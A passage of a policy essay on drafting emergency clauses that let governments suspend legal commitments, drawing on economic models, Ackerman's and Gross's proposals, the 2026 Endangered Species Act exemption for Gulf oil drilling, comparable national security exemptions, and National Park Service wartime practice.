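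The cap applies even to the most extreme claims. A biased government with a moderate need asks for what citizens would want if the need were greater, so its request could be right in some circumstances. But a government whose need is near the maximum wants more than even the maximum would justify, so giving it extra freedom would only produce overspending.

The cap should equal the spending citizens would choose for the average need among all the governments it restrains. Suppose, again as an illustration, that need is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, and that the cap starts to bind when need reaches *t*. The average need above *t* is then (*t* + 2)/2, and the formula becomes *t*/β = (*t* + 2)/2. If β is 0.8, *t* is 1.33 and the cap binds a third of the time. If the government is more tempted and β is 0.4, the rule should be tighter, with *t* at 0.5 and the cap binding three-quarters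 of the time.

This seems to contradict Lohmann, whose banker gives way to extreme shocks, but the two results rest on different assumptions about what outsiders can observe. Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study an intermediate case, in which outsiders can check an official's claim at a cost. When that cost is low enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The official acts freely up to the threshold, and beyond it he can ask for a check and then do whatever the facts justify. Under such a rule, an army might be free to run a shell factory at night for up to ten days a month, but have to show an inspector its shell stocks before running it for longer.

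Officials who want an exception should have to prove the need for it, and a commitment should allow fewer exceptions if its defenders cannot check that need. Some discretion will usually remain because, as Halac and Yared point out in their work on fiscal rules, a constitution cannot prescribe a response to every shock.

### What the override cost consists of, and who pays it

The worked example treats the minister's 60 as a loss to him alone, but some penalties hurt everybody. A six-month delay punishes the minister and also holds up the shells. Economists call such pure waste "money burning", and it is sometimes worth accepting. Banks, for instance, charge customers who withdraw a fixed deposit early, and Ambrus and Egorov show that such penalties can be part of the best possible savings contract even though they burn money.

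With *b* up to 150, a minister who faces the right override cost of 60 suspends the rule in a third of emergencies. If all 60 were waste, the public would lose 20 per emergency, which is worse than the 12 it loses with no device. The clause is better than the ban only if less than 25 of the 60 is waste. A designer should therefore prefer costs that the minister feels but that waste little, such as a recorded vote, a signed, published decision or compensation to the people harmed. In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) advocates compensation for innocent people whom the police detain after a terrorist attack.

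One weakness of compensation is that the treasury pays it, not the minister. If the minister counts only a tenth of what the treasury spends, he treats a payment of 60 as 6. He then suspends the rule whenever *b* is above 46, and the expected loss falls only from 12 to 9.7. The Sable pipeline shows a wider gap between who decides and who bears the consequences. The Energy Secretary gave the order, the company paid a fine that a day's oil sales could cover, and people on the coast bear the risk of a spill.

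Costs can also fall on someone who did nothing wrong, such as a later minister whose budget has to pay for a predecessor's decision. Charging the department that asked for the suspension, in the year it asked, would reduce this problem.

The Roman Republic made the officials who declared an emergency give up power. Its two chief executives, the consuls, could appoint a dictator at the Senate's suggestion, but a consul could not appoint himself. The dictator served for at most six months, with no renewal. According to Ackerman, Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years and none broke this limit. He doubts this system would work today because few countries would want to replace an experienced leader at the start of a crisis. But a modern law could still require that an official who gains no power from a suspension consent to it.

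### Should the executive be left free?

*Emergency Power and Two-Tiered Legality* (Bradley, 2013) identifies an extralegal approach to the law in wartime, in addition to the strict and accommodation views. The extralegal approach accepts that the president may have to act outside the law.

Posner and Vermeule argue against the strict view, which keeps peacetime rules in force. According to a critical review in The Austrian, they say in their book *The Executive Unbound* that only a powerful executive can cope with an emergency, because legislatures debate endlessly and at best produce general rules. In *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, they add that lawmakers are no more likely to mistreat minorities in an emergency than at other times, and that courts are less able to correct such mistreatment during emergencies. If they are right, making commitments harder to override will either fail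 to stop the executive or slow it down when speed matters most.

The need for speed is a good reason to let an official act first, but not to let him continue for months without anybody's approval. The EPA's pause in penalising missed pollution monitoring lasted more than five months in 2020, which gave Congress plenty of time to vote. Even if officials undercount long-term harm just as much in peacetime, they still undercount it in war. The weakness of courts may only mean that somebody else should review officials' decisions.

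The claim that executives will ignore the law anyway is harder to test. When the Defense Production Act lapsed before the Gulf War, President Bush looked for other statutes, which suggests he wanted legal authority. Ackerman observes that no president used the Cold War to hold American Communists as "enemy combatants", although a 1950 statute might have been stretched to allow it. Presidents evidently care about legal cover, but neither case shows the law stopping a president from doing something he badly wanted to do.

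The minister's motives also matter. *State of Emergency*, a hostile review in The American Conservative of another of the pair's books, attacks them for trusting presidents to behave like statesmen. In the worked example, free discretion is nearly harmless if the minister counts 80% of the loss but does real damage if he counts 40%. Anyone who wants to leave him free has to give a reason to expect the higher figure, and an official whose superiors judge him on output is more likely to be near the lower one.

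Posner and Vermeule's better argument, in *Emergencies and political change*, is that a crisis can free a country from a "sclerotic" status quo. Wars do remove some bad rules. But a crisis also lets officials enact proposals they had ready beforehand, as Higgs found with the PATRIOT Act. A government that thinks a rule is bad can repeal it openly once the panic has passed.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

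Ackerman also rejects absolute rules, because he thinks politicians facing a frightened public will break them and be applauded for it. He would instead make emergency powers easy to obtain but hard to keep. The executive could act alone for one week, or for two if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority could then extend the powers for two or three months. Another two months would require 60% of the votes, the next two 70%, and every extension after that 80%. Within about seven and a half months of the attack, a fifth of the legislators could end the emergency.

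A high threshold would achieve little immediately after an attack, when almost everyone votes for emergency powers. It can do more later, because a legislator who has already voted for the powers twice can vote against them without looking weak. Ackerman also expects the executive to use its powers more gently if it knows it will soon need its opponents' votes.

Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, replies that if politicians are as panicky or opportunistic as Ackerman says, they will not pass a law to restrain themselves. This is a serious objection to a reform proposed during a crisis. It has less force in quiet times, when neither party knows which of them will be in office for the next emergency and each has reason to fear how the other would use it. Ackerman accepts that the US Constitution is too hard to amend and suggests an ordinary statute instead. Even if Congress passed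 one, a later Congress could abolish the 80% requirement by a simple majority, since a legislature cannot bind its successors.

Ackerman acknowledges that officials might use emergency powers more often simply because they were available. He also designed his scheme for occasional terrorist attacks, after which the need for special powers fades. In a long war, that need may grow while the required majority rises, and a small minority could then demand favours in return for its votes.

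The scheme suits harms that build up over time. A week in detention harms a prisoner much less than a year does. But if the army needs only a day to bulldoze a wood, the vote three months later comes too late, so the designer has to make suspension hard before the army can act at all.

### Gross's open illegality

The legal scholar Oren Gross proposed in 2003 that officials who believe they must break the law should do so openly and then ask the public to approve. If the public refuses, the officials may face legal liability. Ackerman explains that the proposal is attractive because courts never have to stretch the law to excuse what happened. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from their homes. Sixty years later, Ackerman still worried that judges might extend the ruling to Arab Americans, and the Court did not disown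 it until 2018.

In theory, Gross's scheme is better than a fixed override cost. Suppose the minister expects a penalty of at least 60, which the public will cancel if *b* turns out to be above 100. He then suspends the rule only when suspension is justified, so he never incurs the penalty and nothing is wasted.

A penalty that applies only if the public disapproves depends on the public judging fairly, and the public may be frightened or grateful. *Emergency Unamendability*, an article on changing constitutions in a crisis, notes that President George W. Bush's approval rating reached 90% after the attacks of September 2001, and suggests that he might have won a constitutional amendment. If a minister thinks he has a 90% chance of approval whatever he does, a penalty of 60 becomes an expected penalty of only 6.

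Ackerman himself objects that officials who make a virtue of breaking the law may stir up more fear and break it further. The scheme also needs a real threat of liability, but Section 707 of the Defense Production Act removes much of that threat in advance for companies that follow orders. An official who quietly stops enforcing a rule never has to ask for approval.

### The democratic objection

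Each of these devices except Gross's lets one government make decisions harder for a later one, which voters may have chosen because they wanted something different. The later government can also see the emergency, which the earlier one could only imagine. This raises the question of why people who are no longer in charge should have a say.

The objection is weak against a clause that requires the later government to give reasons, sign its decision and hold a recorded vote, because a majority can still suspend the rule and voters learn who did it. A supermajority requirement is harder to defend because it lets a minority decide. Under Ackerman's scheme, 21 senators out of 100 could end emergency powers that 79 wanted to keep. He can answer that the minority only restores the ordinary law and cannot impose its own programme. This answer is persuasive when the ordinary law protects people from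 detention without trial, which both sides might need one day, but less so when a bare majority passed the rule last year and now wants to require an 80% vote to suspend it.

When the harm is irreversible, the objection that protecting a rule limits future voters becomes an argument against suspending it. If this year's government drains a marsh to build an airfield, no later majority can restore the marsh by voting. Suspending the rule then takes more choices away from future voters than keeping it would, and they have no vote in the decision.

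## Writing the emergency clause

An emergency clause sets how hard a commitment is to suspend, and its drafter has to make seven choices: who can suspend the commitment, what they must find first, which activities the suspension covers, how long it lasts, what public record is kept, how the harm is mitigated, and how the decision is reviewed. Getting six of these right does little good if the seventh lets an official avoid them. For example, Congress put both a demanding exemption and an easy one in the same section of the US Endangered Species Act (ESA), and in March 2026 the government used the easy one to release a whole industry from the Act.

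### The two exemptions in the Endangered Species Act

Section 7 of the ESA forbids federal agencies to authorise, fund or carry out anything likely to jeopardise the survival of a listed species or damage its critical habitat. An agency whose plans might do harm must consult one of two government wildlife services, which writes a biological opinion. If the service finds jeopardy, it must look for a "reasonable and prudent alternative" that lets the project go ahead with less harm. The opinion normally comes with an incidental take statement, which sets conditions and protects anyone who follows them from liability for harming protected animals.

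Congress added exemptions to the Endangered Species Act in 1978, after protections for a small fish called the snail darter had stopped work on the Tellico Dam in Tennessee. A committee of six senior federal officials and one person from each affected state, nicknamed the God Squad, decides whether to grant them. The Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) describes the ordinary procedure in sections 7(g) and 7(h). A project can reach the committee only after a wildlife service has found that it would violate the Act. The Interior or Commerce Secretary then has 20 days to check that the applicant consulted in good faith and has not already committed resources irreversibly. After a formal hearing, the Secretary reports to the committee on alternatives, public benefits and possible mitigation.

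The committee may grant the exemption only if no reasonable alternative exists, the project's benefits clearly outweigh those of other courses of action, the project matters regionally or nationally, and nobody has made forbidden commitments in the meantime. At least five members must vote for it in person. The committee must also order measures to reduce the harm, and the applicant must pay for them. The Secretary of State can stop the process by certifying that the exemption would break a treaty.

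Before 2026 the committee had met three times and granted two exemptions. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that sued over the 2026 exemption, describes both in its *First Amended Complaint for Vacatur and Declaratory Relief* (2026). In 1979 the committee let the builders of Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming proceed on several conditions, including that they set up a trust fund for whooping crane habitat. In 1991 the Bureau of Land Management sought exemptions for 44 timber sales in Oregon forests where the northern spotted owl lived. After three weeks of evidence before a judge in January 1992, the committee considered each sale separately, exempting 13 and rejecting 31. A court later overturned that decision, according to Earthjustice's *Gulf Environmental Groups Sue Trump Administration*.

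Section 7(j) avoids nearly all of this. The committee must exempt "any agency action" once the Secretary of Defense finds the exemption "necessary for reasons of national security". Congress did not define those reasons or say what a finding had to contain, and no Secretary of Defense made one for 48 years.

### The Gulf of Mexico exemption

Federal waters in the Gulf of Mexico produce about two million barrels of oil a day, or 15% of American crude. They are also the only home of Rice's whale. The government's latest estimate, from 2022, put the population at 51. KIOS's *U.S. exempts oil industry from protecting Gulf animals, for 'national security'* (2026) reports that the population fell by as much as 22% after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and that scientists think the death of one more whale could push the species towards extinction.

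In May 2025 the National Marine Fisheries Service issued a biological opinion on the whole Gulf oil programme. The Service found that the programme was likely to jeopardise Rice's whale because ships serving the industry would hit and kill the animals. It also identified an alternative, which relied on technology to help ships detect and avoid the whales. Drilling could therefore continue, and the ordinary exemption was unavailable because it requires that no such alternative exist.

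The opinion replaced one from 2020 that a federal judge in Maryland had struck down in 2024, partly for underestimating the risk of oil spills. Ending the 2020 opinion at once would have left every operator in the Gulf without protection from liability, so the judge twice postponed the effect of the ruling, finally to 21 May 2025. The new opinion came out a day before that deadline, and drilling never stopped.

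Both sides sued over the new opinion on the day it appeared. Environmental groups asked the Maryland court to strike it down as too weak, while Louisiana, the American Petroleum Institute and Chevron told a court in Louisiana that it was too strict. On 23 January 2026 the Louisiana court agreed with the industry and sent the opinion back for revision, but left it in force. Three days later, according to NRDC, the Interior Department's chief lawyer emailed the Pentagon's general counsel. He acknowledged that the ruling did not immediately affect drilling, but worried that the Maryland court might decide differently.

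Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in his finding, signed on 13 March, that the lawsuits themselves were the threat to national security. In the version published by the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, he reasoned that if a court struck down the 2025 opinion, regulators could approve the roughly 6,000 applications they receive each year only one by one, and production would halt. He claimed that the armed forces would then have less fuel and that Russia and Iran would earn more from their own oil. Even without such a ruling, he added, the lawsuits took up officials' time and discouraged companies from investing.

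Hegseth acknowledged in his finding that no oil and gas activity in the Gulf had yet stopped. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* quotes him as acting "to eliminate the threat of vacatur, rather than waiting to see if it materializes". (Vacatur is the striking down of an official decision.) He cited one trade press article and one company's statement in a lawsuit to support his claim that uncertainty was disrupting long-term planning.

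Hegseth's legal fear was reasonable. The Maryland judge had said in 2024 that precedent required striking down an unlawful opinion, and the industry had escaped a shutdown only because the judge chose to delay doing so. But that delay shows how a court can enforce the Act without stopping oil production. The evidence of a current oil shortage was much weaker. American oil production set a record in 2025, and Gulf output rose by 111,000 barrels a day that year. On 26 March, with the United States at war with Iran and the Strait of Hormuz closed to tankers, President Trump told reporters that the country had "so much oil" that it did not need the strait.

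The committee met on 31 March for 17 minutes. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf*, reports that Hegseth spoke about the war and told the members that "we cannot allow our own rules to weaken our standing". Several members observed that the law gave them no choice once he had made his finding, and all six voted for the exemption. No state representative attended. The order took effect immediately and exempted from the ESA all oil and gas exploration, development and production under the federal programme in the Gulf. Earthjustice counts at least 20 threatened and endangered species that the exemption could affect.

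### How other statutes word the exemption

Congress has written many other national security exemptions, and their terms vary widely. The table compares section 7(j) with five of them. Four come from environmental statutes: the Clean Water Act, the Clean Air Act, the Marine Mammal Protection Act and the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), which governs waste.

The fifth, 10 U.S.C. 1107, protects soldiers. In December 1990, as American troops prepared for the Gulf War, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted a rule that let the Defense Department give them investigational drugs without their consent when getting it was "not feasible". The department used the rule for a pill against nerve gas and a vaccine against botulism. Some veterans later suspected these had made them ill, and in 1998 Congress allowed only the President to waive consent.

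| Clause | Who decides, on what finding | What it can cover | Time limit | Report | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESA, section 7(j) | Defense Secretary: "necessary for reasons of national security" | "Any agency action", including permits for private companies | None | None | Gulf oil and gas, 2026 |
| RCRA, section 6001 | President: "paramount interest of the United States" | Waste facilities of federal agencies | One year, renewable | To Congress each January | Air Force site at Groom Lake, Nevada ("Area 51"), from 1995, with repeated renewals |
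| Clean Water Act, section 313 | President: "paramount interest of the United States" | Federal sources of pollution, and property "uniquely military in nature" | One year, renewable; review every three years for military property | To Congress each January | Fort Allen, Puerto Rico, for a refugee camp, 1980 |
| Clean Air Act, section 112(i)(4) | President: control technology "is not available", and national security interest | Any stationary source, public or private | Two years, renewable | To Congress on each exemption | None before 2025; well over a hundred industrial sites since |
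| Marine Mammal Protection Act, section 101(f) | Defense Secretary, after conferring with the wildlife authorities: "necessary for national defense" | The Defense Department's own actions | Two years, renewable | To the armed services committees within 30 days | Naval sonar, 2006 and 2007 |
| 10 U.S.C. 1107(f) | President, in writing: consent is "not in the interests of national security" | One drug in "a particular military operation" | None stated, but tied to the operation | To the defence committees | No known waiver |

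### Who decides, and on what finding

The argument for letting the Defense Secretary decide is that he knows what the armed forces need. It works best for the Marine Mammal Protection Act, where the question is whether the navy needs to train with sonar. It is weaker for section 7(j), since Hegseth was judging commercial leases that another department manages. NRDC complains that nothing shows he consulted the commands that supply the military with fuel. The Department of War records that his staff did coordinate with the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys the fuel. But most of the finding concerns lawsuits and the oil market, about which a defence secretary has no special knowledge.

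Requiring the president's signature should restrict exemptions to a few serious cases, because he has little time and many interests to balance, and the press notices what he signs. But a president can get round this by approving many exemptions at once, as happened under the Clean Air Act. In March 2025 the EPA set up an email address where companies could ask for exemptions from limits on toxic air pollution. President Trump then granted them in batches, with a list of plants attached to each proclamation. A drafter who wants to prevent this should require a separate signature, with separate reasons, for each site.

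Committees are slow, but their members can disagree. In 1992 the members of the Endangered Species Committee reviewed 44 timber sales and found that most did not qualify for an exemption. Section 7(j) keeps the committee but removes its discretion, so six officials can vote for an exemption and each can truthfully deny having decided on it. If only one official has a choice, it is more honest for that official to sign the exemption alone.

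The wording of the finding determines what the official has to prove. "Necessary for reasons of national security" could cover almost anything that affects the economy, and Hegseth's finding states that "economic security is fundamental to national security". Drafters like such phrases because a list of approved reasons might omit one needed in an emergency nobody foresaw. They could keep that flexibility and still require particular facts, such as which operation would run short, of what, by how much and by when. Hegseth would have had difficulty supplying these facts because his finding concerned a ruling that no court had made.

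The Clean Air Act allows an exemption only if the technology needed to meet the standard "is not available". The 2025 proclamations declared it unavailable, although the EPA had concluded in 2024 that most coal plants already met the new limit on toxic metals. Such a condition helps only if someone other than the person who wants the exemption has to confirm that it is met. A better clause would require the agency's engineers to certify, plant by plant, that no supplier could deliver the equipment in time.

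### Which activities, and for how long

Most of the clauses in the table apply only to the government's own activities. Their drafters seem to have been thinking of a base, a ship or a waste pit. The same restriction in section 7(j) would have prevented the Gulf exemption, because the section covers private oil companies only through the phrase "any agency action", which includes granting a permit.

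The case for broader wording is that private companies make most of what an army uses. Exempting a barracks does little good if a shell factory cannot get a permit. A drafter can extend the exemption to private work that fills an identified military contract, which would cover the factory but not an oil company selling to the general market. The Clean Water Act adds a different kind of useful limit by barring the President from exempting federal sites from its toxic pollutant standards, so the most dangerous discharges stay regulated in any emergency.

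Under the Federal Register's *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), the Gulf exemption lasts "for the duration of those actions". A separate document, the 2025 biological opinion, defines the actions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), they include all existing leases and any new ones issued through 2029, and the opinion assumes that a lease lasts 40 years. An exemption that Hegseth justified partly by a war in 2026 could therefore still apply in 2069.

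A long exemption gives a company certainty about the rules for the offshore platform it is building now. A platform takes years to plan and costs billions of dollars, and a company will not build one under a permission that expires in twelve months. But the same need does not apply to leases that nobody has sold yet, which the exemption also covers.

One-year and two-year limits on exemptions are common, but presidents can renew the exemptions routinely, as they do with national emergencies. President Clinton first exempted the Groom Lake site in 1995, when former workers were suing over the burning of toxic waste there, and presidents of both parties have renewed the exemption year after year. These renewals do less harm than they might because the exemption covers only requirements that would disclose classified information. For broader exemptions, a drafter can cap the number of renewals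 or make each one harder to obtain than the last.

The clause should also specify when the period starts. In April 2025 President Trump gave a group of coal plants two years' relief from standards that would not bind them until July 2027. The two years ran from July 2027, so he was declaring in 2025 what technology would be unavailable in 2029. Counting from the day of signature would have prevented this.

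### The public record and the mitigation

The ESA's ordinary procedure requires hearings and documents to be open to the public before the committee votes, but Section 7(j) has no such requirement. The notice of the March meeting did not describe the exemption in any detail, and Jane Davenport, a lawyer at the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife, told KIOS that the public did not know what the committee was supposed to consider. The Interior Department streamed the meeting online but posted Hegseth's finding and two supporting memos from energy officials only after the vote. The public therefore could not read the argument before the vote and respond to it, for example by pointing out that Gulf production was at a record.

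Officials sometimes have a good reason for secrecy. A notice explaining exactly why the navy needs to use sonar in a certain strait could reveal to an enemy where its submarines are. The Marine Mammal Protection Act lets the Defense Secretary send Congress his reasons for an exemption in classified form. An emergency clause can likewise require the government always to publish which rule is suspended, where and until when, while giving its reasons only to a committee of the legislature. The Gulf documents contained nothing that the government was unwilling to publish a few hours later.

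The Gulf exemption is hardest to interpret on mitigation, meaning measures that reduce the harm while the rule is suspended. The ordinary procedure requires the committee to order such measures and make the applicant pay for them. The committee decided that this requirement did not apply, because the Defense Secretary had made a finding and there was no applicant. It added that the exempted oil programme already contained "robust avoidance or minimization measures", which "shall continue to be implemented under this Order".

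Nobody seems sure which measures these are. The Congressional Research Service takes them to be the precautions that regulators had built into the programme before they consulted the wildlife services. On that reading, the alternative from the consultation that was meant to stop ships from killing Rice's whales may no longer bind anyone. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program reads the order as keeping the precautions against ship strikes, but cannot tell how anyone would enforce them when the whole activity is exempt from the ESA. Private citizens can sue people who violate the ESA, but because of the exemption, a company that ignores a whale warning in the Gulf no longer violates it.

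A drafter can avoid this confusion by making the exemption conditional. If a company breaks the conditions, it loses the exemption and the original rule applies to it again, with all the penalties and rights to sue. This gives the company its own reason to meet conditions such as keeping a lookout for whales. The conditions need to be written in the order itself, since people will argue about anything it incorporates by reference to a 600-page opinion.

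In an extreme emergency, compulsory mitigation may itself be the obstacle, since a ship that has to slow down for whales arrives late. This supports only letting the official drop a particular measure for a stated reason, and Hegseth did not claim that avoiding whales had reduced the armed forces' oil supply.

### Review by a court

The Gulf exemption soon ended the lawsuit that had prompted it. On 25 June 2026 the Maryland court dismissed the environmental groups' case against the 2025 opinion as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide, so the groups never got a ruling on whether the opinion protected the whale. Noe, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas*, report that the court dismissed the case because the exemption had removed the requirements the groups were trying to enforce.

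The Center for Biological Diversity had already sued to stop the March meeting, but a judge in Washington refused, partly because announcing a meeting is probably not a final decision that a court can review. After the vote, the Center amended its complaint to challenge the exemption itself, and NRDC and a coalition of other environmental groups brought two more suits in the same court. The challengers argued that the committee had skipped every step of the procedure and that Hegseth's finding had no rational basis because it relied on relief that, in Earthjustice's words, a court "might grant" in the future.

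The outcome depended on which court could hear these arguments. Section 7(n) of the ESA sends challenges to the committee's decisions under section 7(h) to the federal courts of appeals. The groups contended that this did not cover a decision made under section 7(j) without any of the section 7(h) procedure. The U.S. government's *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff’s Amended Complaint* (2026) replied that only the courts of appeals could review either kind of exemption. The Washington court agreed with the government and dismissed the three suits on 16, 20 and 23 November. In the first ruling, which RTTNews' *Court Dismisses Challenge To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling* (2026) quotes, it held that Congress had created a single type of exemption and "funneled challenges to those exemptions to the courts of appeals". The dismissal included the claims against Hegseth's finding.

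So the government treated the exemption as a section 7(h) decision when arguing about where to sue, but not when arguing about what procedure the committee had to follow. The Act may well support both positions, because section 7(j) sets aside other provisions only so far as they would prevent the exemption. A drafter who adds a fast route to an older statute should still go through that statute line by line and specify which existing safeguards apply to the new route.

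Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026) describes the litigation as of 1 December. The environmental groups had 60 days to appeal against the dismissals. Their separate petitions in the courts of appeals had been consolidated in the Fifth Circuit, in the oil-producing South, and that court dismissed them at the groups' request. It also refused to let the Center for Biological Diversity join the case. The remaining challengers are oil and gas interests. On 6 January 2027 the court will hear argument on whether the committee can impose mitigation as a condition of an exemption. If the industry wins, the exemption will stand without its mitigation conditions, which are the only protection it contains.

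None of these rulings decided whether the exemption was necessary for national security. Even a court with jurisdiction might have avoided the question, since judges tend to defer to the military's view of what it needs. A drafter can allow for this by including conditions that a judge can check without military expertise, such as whether the right person signed, named an operation and gave notice on time.

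The soldiers' consent rule shows how a court can enforce such a condition. In December 2003 a federal judge, Emmet Sullivan, stopped the Pentagon's compulsory anthrax vaccinations. He found that the vaccine was investigational when used against inhaled anthrax, and that the Pentagon had neither the soldiers' consent nor a presidential waiver. He had to decide only whether the President had signed, not whether troops needed the vaccine. The Pentagon could still avoid the rule by having the vaccine reclassified. Eight days later the FDA declared it effective against inhaled anthrax, and Sullivan lifted his order. In October 2004 he struck down the FDA's declaration because the public had not had a proper chance to comment, and vaccination was voluntary for the next two years.

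A review provision must also specify whether the suspension applies while the court is deciding. The Gulf order, like the Sable pipeline order, took effect on signature, and it took the challengers eight months to learn that they were in the wrong court. If a suspension would cause irreversible harm, it should take effect only after a short delay, unless the official certifies that the delay would cause a specified military loss.

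For the town that banned vehicles from its park, the seven choices might produce a clause like this:

> The council may admit army lorries to the park if the garrison commander certifies in writing which deliveries are late, by how long, and why the road round the park cannot carry them. The permission covers only vehicles that the army owns or has hired for those deliveries. It ends 30 days after the council signs it, and the council may renew it twice. The clerk must publish the certificate three days before the first lorry enters. The army must pay for a warden at each gate, and the permission lapses on any day when a gate has no warden. Any resident may ask the county court to decide whether these conditions have been met.

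The commander supplies the facts and the council decides, so the person who wants the lorries in the park cannot admit them himself. Overriding the protection is a small burden for a commander with a real problem and a considerable one for a commander who merely wants a shorter journey. The clause has gaps. If a commander needed the road within the hour, the three days would have to come after the first lorry rather than before it, and the council would have to accept that opponents could no longer stop the first day's traffic.

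### What rare use proves

Drafting alone cannot explain why two emergency clauses went largely unused for so long, though defenders of such clauses often point out how rarely officials use them. Officials almost never used Section 7(j) until 2026, and they did not use the Clean Air Act's exemption at all from 1990 to 2025. President Trump then used the Clean Air Act exemption for well over a hundred sites within a year. The wording of both clauses had stayed the same.

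A clause may go unused because it is hard to use or because nobody wants to use it. For the ESA, the Congressional Research Service favours the second explanation. Most federal projects never need a formal consultation, and when one does, the wildlife service usually finds that the project is safe or that some alternative will make it so. Agencies have therefore seldom had a reason to ask for an exemption. The services may also avoid conclusions that would lead to an exemption because they know one is available, as the central banker in Lohmann's model gives way before the government overrules her.

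The better test is to look at what officials did when they wanted a suspension. In 1979, for example, the committee considered the Tellico Dam under the ordinary procedure and unanimously refused it an exemption, partly because the dam was a poor investment even though it was nearly finished. The clause had worked as intended, but later that year Congress exempted the dam in a spending bill, and its builders closed the gates. Counting only the committee's decisions would miss this exemption and wrongly record the snail darter as protected.

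The consent rule has a better but imperfect record on this test. Under a companion provision that Congress passed in 2003, only the President can waive a soldier's right to refuse a product that the FDA has authorised for emergency use. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised this way, and the Pentagon was eager for troops to take them, but for about eight months it offered them without requiring them. In August 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin announced that he would ask President Biden for a waiver by mid-September if the FDA had not fully approved a vaccine by then. The FDA approved one two weeks later, and Austin made vaccination compulsory the next day. The need for a presidential signature had evidently held the Pentagon back, but nobody can know whether Biden would have signed.

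The need for an exemption can also be smaller than officials claim. From 2002 the Defense Department repeatedly asked Congress for further exemptions from environmental law, arguing that the existing rules interfered with training. Congress granted some, including one for marine mammals, but not those from the Clean Air Act and two hazardous waste laws. In March 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the department had not made a sound business case for them. The GAO found that environmental rules had caused units to delay, cancel or change some exercises, but the department's readiness data did not show that compliance was making the forces less ready overall.

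The GAO's approach would be a sensible condition to write into an emergency clause. Before widening or renewing an exemption, an official would have to show from existing records what burden the rule had imposed, and an auditor would report on whether the records supported the claim. The Gulf exemption would have been harder to justify under this condition, because oil output had reached a record while the rule was in force.

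Use of Section 7(j) may not stay rare. NRDC points out that President Trump has directed the committee to meet every quarter. The Congressional Research Service has raised the possibility that officials could use the same approach for oil in other regions, for fishing, or for water supply where they regard it as a security concern. They would need only another finding from the Defense Secretary. In the Gulf case, that took less than seven weeks from the first email to his signature.

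## How an agency can hold a rule under production pressure

Most wartime requests to set a rule aside go by letter to the agency that applies it and never reach a defence secretary or a special committee. The official who has to reply has fewer staff than in peacetime, and local newspapers accuse him of holding up the war. If he agrees, the rule is set aside without anyone invoking the emergency clause. Officials who refused, or gave away less than the applicant wanted, have used three tactics. They made the applicant prove the need, showed that the rule was not reducing output, or published the test for a decision before anyone knew the outcome.

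### What parks lost around the First World War

In 1909 President Theodore Roosevelt set aside 615,000 acres of Washington State as Mount Olympus National Monument, partly to protect a herd of elk. According to the National Park Service, President Woodrow Wilson cut it to about 328,000 acres in 1915. War had broken out in Europe, arms makers needed manganese, and Wilson's informants had told him the mountains contained some. Post Alley's *How Harold L. Ickes Saved Olympic Peninsula Forests* (2025) reports that nobody found a significant deposit, and that timber companies took the Douglas fir, spruce and cedar instead. The United States did not enter the war for another two years, so the government had plenty of time to have a geologist check for manganese before it moved the boundary.

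In May 1918 Interior Secretary Franklin Lane allowed cattle into remote parts of every national park except Yellowstone, provided they did no harm to natural features. The National Park Service later wrote, in a confidential report on its work during the Second World War, that the cattle had added a negligible amount to the nation's food. They had also fouled streams and campgrounds, trampled plants, and worn away stream banks and archaeological ruins. The last cattle left the parks ten years after the Armistice.

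In both cases the government accepted a claim of military need and later learned that it had little basis. The comparison with the next war is imperfect because a different agency, the Forest Service, ran the monument in 1915.

### Drury's seven questions

Newton Drury became director of the National Park Service in August 1940. That November, more than a year before the attack on Pearl Harbor, he sent every office a list of questions to ask about any request to use park land for defence. In substance they were:

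1. Does the request come from a federal agency that the President has designated as a defence agency?
2. If not, has the applicant shown a connection with the defence programme?
3. Has the applicant shown that defence requires this use, and that it will not cause irreparable damage?
4. Is there evidence that the applicant has considered and exhausted every plan that avoids the park?
5. Have field officials who could suggest alternatives reviewed the request, and do they agree to it?
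6. If the use is essential, what conditions would protect the park?
7. Will the applicant repair the damage afterwards?

The National Park Service's *The War and Postwar Years, 1940–1963* sums up Drury's standard for mining, logging and grazing as "critical necessity" rather than convenience, with the burden of proof on the applicant. In Halac and Yared's model, outsiders can check an official's claim, but checking takes work. This helps to explain the appeal of Drury's standard, which made the applicant do much of that work.

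The fourth question is the most demanding. A logging company could truthfully say that the air force needed spruce for planes, but it would have a much harder time showing that no other spruce would do. The third question is stricter than Drury was in practice. Read literally, it rules out felling ancient forest however great the need, whereas he accepted that the Service would have to allow it in the parks, as a last resort, if the country faced a vital shortage.

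He readily allowed uses that did not consume park resources. The National Park Service's *50 Nifty Finds #45* counts 2,396 wartime permits, more than half of them for minor, short-term uses such as manoeuvres and overnight camps. The Navy turned Yosemite's grand hotel into a convalescent hospital.

In late 1942 the War Production Board, which directed American war industry, was looking for bronze, and a bill in Congress would have made the Service hand over its historic cannon and statues. Drury replied that the government could replace a building's brass trimmings after the war at about their original cost, but could never replace a cannon captured at Saratoga. The board surveyed the collection, found almost 985 tons of metal in it, and agreed to take historic objects and cannon from before 1865 only if other sources ran out, which never happened.

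### The Olympic spruce dispute

Sitka spruce was the best timber for building aircraft. Between the wars, manufacturers switched to aluminium and loggers cut most of the accessible spruce for other purposes. When metal ran short in the Second World War, much of the remaining spruce stood in or near Olympic National Park, which Congress had created around the old monument in 1938.

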